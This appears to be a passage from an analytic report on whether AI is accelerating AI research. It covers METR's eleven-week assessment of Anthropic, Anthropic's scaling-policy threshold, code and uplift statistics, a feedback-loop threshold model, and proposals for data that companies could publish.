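GATE, by contrast, has overestimated investment, with even its cautious version predicting far more than companies spend. Its default growth rate for the world economy in 2027 is nearly eight times the recent average of 3% a year. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are too new to judge, but the latest one will be clearly testable within 13 months.

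## How strong the loops are inside AI companies

A few AI companies hold the data needed to measure the feedback loops, and they mostly keep it private. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

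### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the analysis for free. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR couldn't freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

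The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and compare their slopes.

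METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined trend less reliable than Anthropic's.

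The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in April 2026, and otherwise no change in the trend. Adding recent internal models, whose scores outsiders can't check, raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

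Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, though METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's conclusion may therefore be better supported than the public figures suggest. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

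A doubling would be very surprising by the standards of a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The top of METR's range for one company is now three times, but the range covers only tasks with clearly defined success.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

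METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Growing compute is an alternative explanation for rising model scores, because a larger training run raises a model's score even if AI did none of the research. In Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 ECI points. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores only 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. One unusually large run could therefore change the trend for months.

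Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A rough calculation makes this plausible even without the private data. Effective training compute had been growing about 16-fold a year, of which better software contributed 3.6-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale gives about 256-fold a year. If software had kept improving at its old rate, training compute would have had to grow about 70-fold in a year to match this. Anthropic's total spending on compute grows only about fourfold a year. A company can make a jump like that once by moving chips from other work, but it can't keep doing it.

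Compute for experiments is harder to rule out. Extra experiments speed up software research whether people or AI systems propose them, and hiring speeds it up too. To isolate AI's contribution, METR had to judge how fast software would have improved with the same chips and staff but without AI help. Nobody can observe that case, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its judgment.

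Even the people involved may not know how much AI contributed to their progress. When Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend, Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind it and credited the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that a larger training run was another likely cause. Such interviews can show whether AI played a leading part in a particular discovery, but they can easily miss the effect of an assistant that saves everyone an hour a day, because it isn't the source of any single advance.

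Part of the growth in compute results from better AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. Some of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. It had been growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. Still, the companies use the revenue to buy chips. An analysis that treats all new chips as an outside input fairly describes AI's contribution as a researcher, but it leaves out the loop in which better AI brings in more revenue from customers, which pays for more compute.

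### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its own models, has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

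Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI that was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

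In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy lets expectations count, so this doesn't independently confirm that progress has doubled. Counting expectations seems sensible for a warning, which is most useful before the event. It also avoids an argument that the data can't settle, since an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

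### From lines of code to better models

Companies publish several kinds of figures about AI in their research, and readers often take one for another:

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code AI writes | Over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Time saved on tasks | Staff reports of about 4 times, later about 12 times | Work that AI doesn't speed up |
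| Research output | No direct measurement published | |
| Pace of model progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How much is due to AI |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026). Before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, this amount was about eight times its 2024 level.

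Counting merged code leaves out changes that pass automatic tests but that reviewers reject. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of open-source projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. But eight times as much merged code needn't mean eight times as much research, since engineers may try ideas that weren't worth trying when code took more effort to write.

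Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold rise in code nevertheless implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. If half of the work were coding, and code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code, because even if coding took no time, they could only double the time they spend on the rest. An eightfold rise is inconsistent with those assumptions. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1 instead, and coding is still half of the work, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding is only a quarter of the work, output is multiplied by about 1.7. These are Kwa's opinions, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

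Estimates of how much time AI saves usually come from surveys. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about four times with Mythos Preview, while a METR survey of a wider group of technical workers found 1.4 to 2 times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of their own speed with AI. In a controlled METR study in early 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower, though they believed it had made them faster.

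Direct evidence on research output is patchy. In one internal test, Claude has to make training code run as fast as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52 times a year later. An experienced researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The models' advantage is large, but this task has a clear score and much research does not. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but pass few complex debugging tests. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

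Anthropic has also tested research judgment. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had made a detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from six months earlier. The improvement is evidence of better judgment, but the 64% overstates how well the model's judgment compares with a person's, because the sample included only cases where the person had gone wrong. The test didn't measure how often Claude would have gone wrong where the person was right.

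The broadest measure is the share of research and development that AI "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level supervision. At Anthropic, Claude's share had reached 26% by August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first ones were.

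Such percentages depend on how the company divides up the work and weights each part. If each kind of task counted equally, reading an error log would matter as much as choosing the design of the next model. Weighting tasks by hours, or by how much they delay other work, would give different percentages.

OpenAI's and Google's statements are mostly about how widely they use AI. OpenAI reports that AI assists work in practically all parts of the company, with agents helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement includes a measure of how much faster the research goes. The 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute is more informative, but nobody can calculate a speed-up from it without knowing the starting share.

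### What a doubling of progress requires

AI progress speeds up less than engineering does. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. One set of assumptions gives the lower figure. If engineering is three quarters of research labour, labour speeds up by a factor of 1.42. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, software research speeds up by the square root of that, or 1.19. If software accounts for 80% of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.15.

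Cotra starts from METR's result and applies the same reasoning in reverse to estimate how productive research labour must be. Training compute still grows at its old rate, so software must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, to double overall progress on its own. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI. If labour and experiments are equally important, research labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, and Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times today. This means that every researcher thinks and works ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many researchers.

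The result is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff now report informally, but the agreement is weak evidence. The estimate ranges from 3-fold to 27-fold depending on labour's share of research input, and almost any survey of enthusiastic staff would fall in that range. If labour makes up a third of the input, as Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's spending, a 2- to 3-fold speed-up of software research takes 8 to 27 times as much labour. If labour makes up two thirds, the same speed-up takes only 3 to 5 times as much.

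The 26% is harder to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. If AI does 26% of the work, moving everyone to the remaining 74% speeds up research only 1.35 times. For a tenfold uplift, people would also have to do that 74% more than seven times as fast. AI does help with that part, since people delegate much of it piece by piece. But sevenfold is a large speedup, so either the tenfold figure is too high or the 26% badly undercounts what AI contributes.

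### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September whether AI's help is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first is the returns to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and the third is how much capability rises with software efficiency. They fill in the numbers like this:

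1. Software efficiency has tripled each year. Staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled too, so the returns to research are 1.
2. In Epoch AI's data, a 1% increase in training compute raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. If better software has the same effect as more compute, one extra point takes roughly 15% better software.
3. With returns of 1, making software 15% better takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can sustain itself only if each new ECI point brings at least that much.

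Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain is even rougher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no uplift in February 2025, when Claude Code was released with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold uplift by the release of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Spread evenly, the uplift grows 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

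Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The threshold depends on how fast software improves, and estimates of that differ widely:

| Software progress per year | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The first row is an estimate for pretraining at large scale, and the last is an estimate for everything developers do to improve a model. If the last estimate is right, 9% is already enough. If some software gains work only in larger training runs, the threshold for a fixed stock of chips is higher than the table shows.

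The 9% gain per point is probably too high for the period it covers. It is based on taking the staff survey at face value and assuming that research speeds up as much as people's work does. If labour is half of research input, a fourfold uplift in people's work only doubles research effort, and the gain per point is about 4%. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8.

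This figure is an average since early 2025, however, and may be well below the current value. Going from a 4-fold to a 12-fold uplift triples labour productivity. If that took seven ECI points or fewer, and if faster labour translated fully into research effort, the recent gain per point was above 15%. If labour is half of research input, the increase would have to have taken fewer than four points for the gain to exceed 15%. The two staff reports aren't strictly comparable, so this shows only how little it would take to exceed 15%.

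If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rate, a loop half as strong as a self-sustaining one can double the pace of progress. A loop as strong as the 9% implies would eventually raise the pace to about 2.3 times its old level. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. It is also compatible with a stronger one, because feedback takes time to build up and Anthropic's progress doubled within about a year.

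The two cases look different only later. The speed-up levels off below the threshold unless the loop gets stronger, while progress keeps getting faster above it. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of the faster case would reach superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which makes a levelling-off less likely. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how closely METR could examine them.

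### Figures companies could publish

Leading companies each report different statistics, and Tadepalli, whose simulations depended most on the rate of efficiency progress, finds it unclear whether they are the right ones for forecasting a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues list what would help most:

- **Software efficiency:** how much computation a fixed level of performance takes each year, measured at several model sizes. Public estimates have become uncertain because companies stopped disclosing the training compute of most models after 2024.
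- **Research spending:** the shares that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each grows.
- **AI's contribution:** the share of technical advances that AI produces, and what it still does badly.

Staff numbers would be more useful if companies separated researchers from engineers and other employees. Total research spending would also help, along with an index of the company's chip and labor costs, because falling chip prices change how much research a dollar buys.

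Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence applies more to some of this information than to the rest. A description of a new training method would help a competitor much more than the share of a budget that goes to coding agents would, though a competitor might still learn from that share where the company sees the best returns. If even the budget share is too sensitive to publish, companies could give the figures to governments and outside auditors, as Chan and colleagues propose.

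Experiments could provide evidence that accounts can't. A company could give randomly chosen teams last year's model for a month and compare their results with those of teams using the newest one, which would directly measure the gain per ECI point. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little and doubling both would achieve a lot, a shortage of chips will soon limit what additional AI researchers can do.
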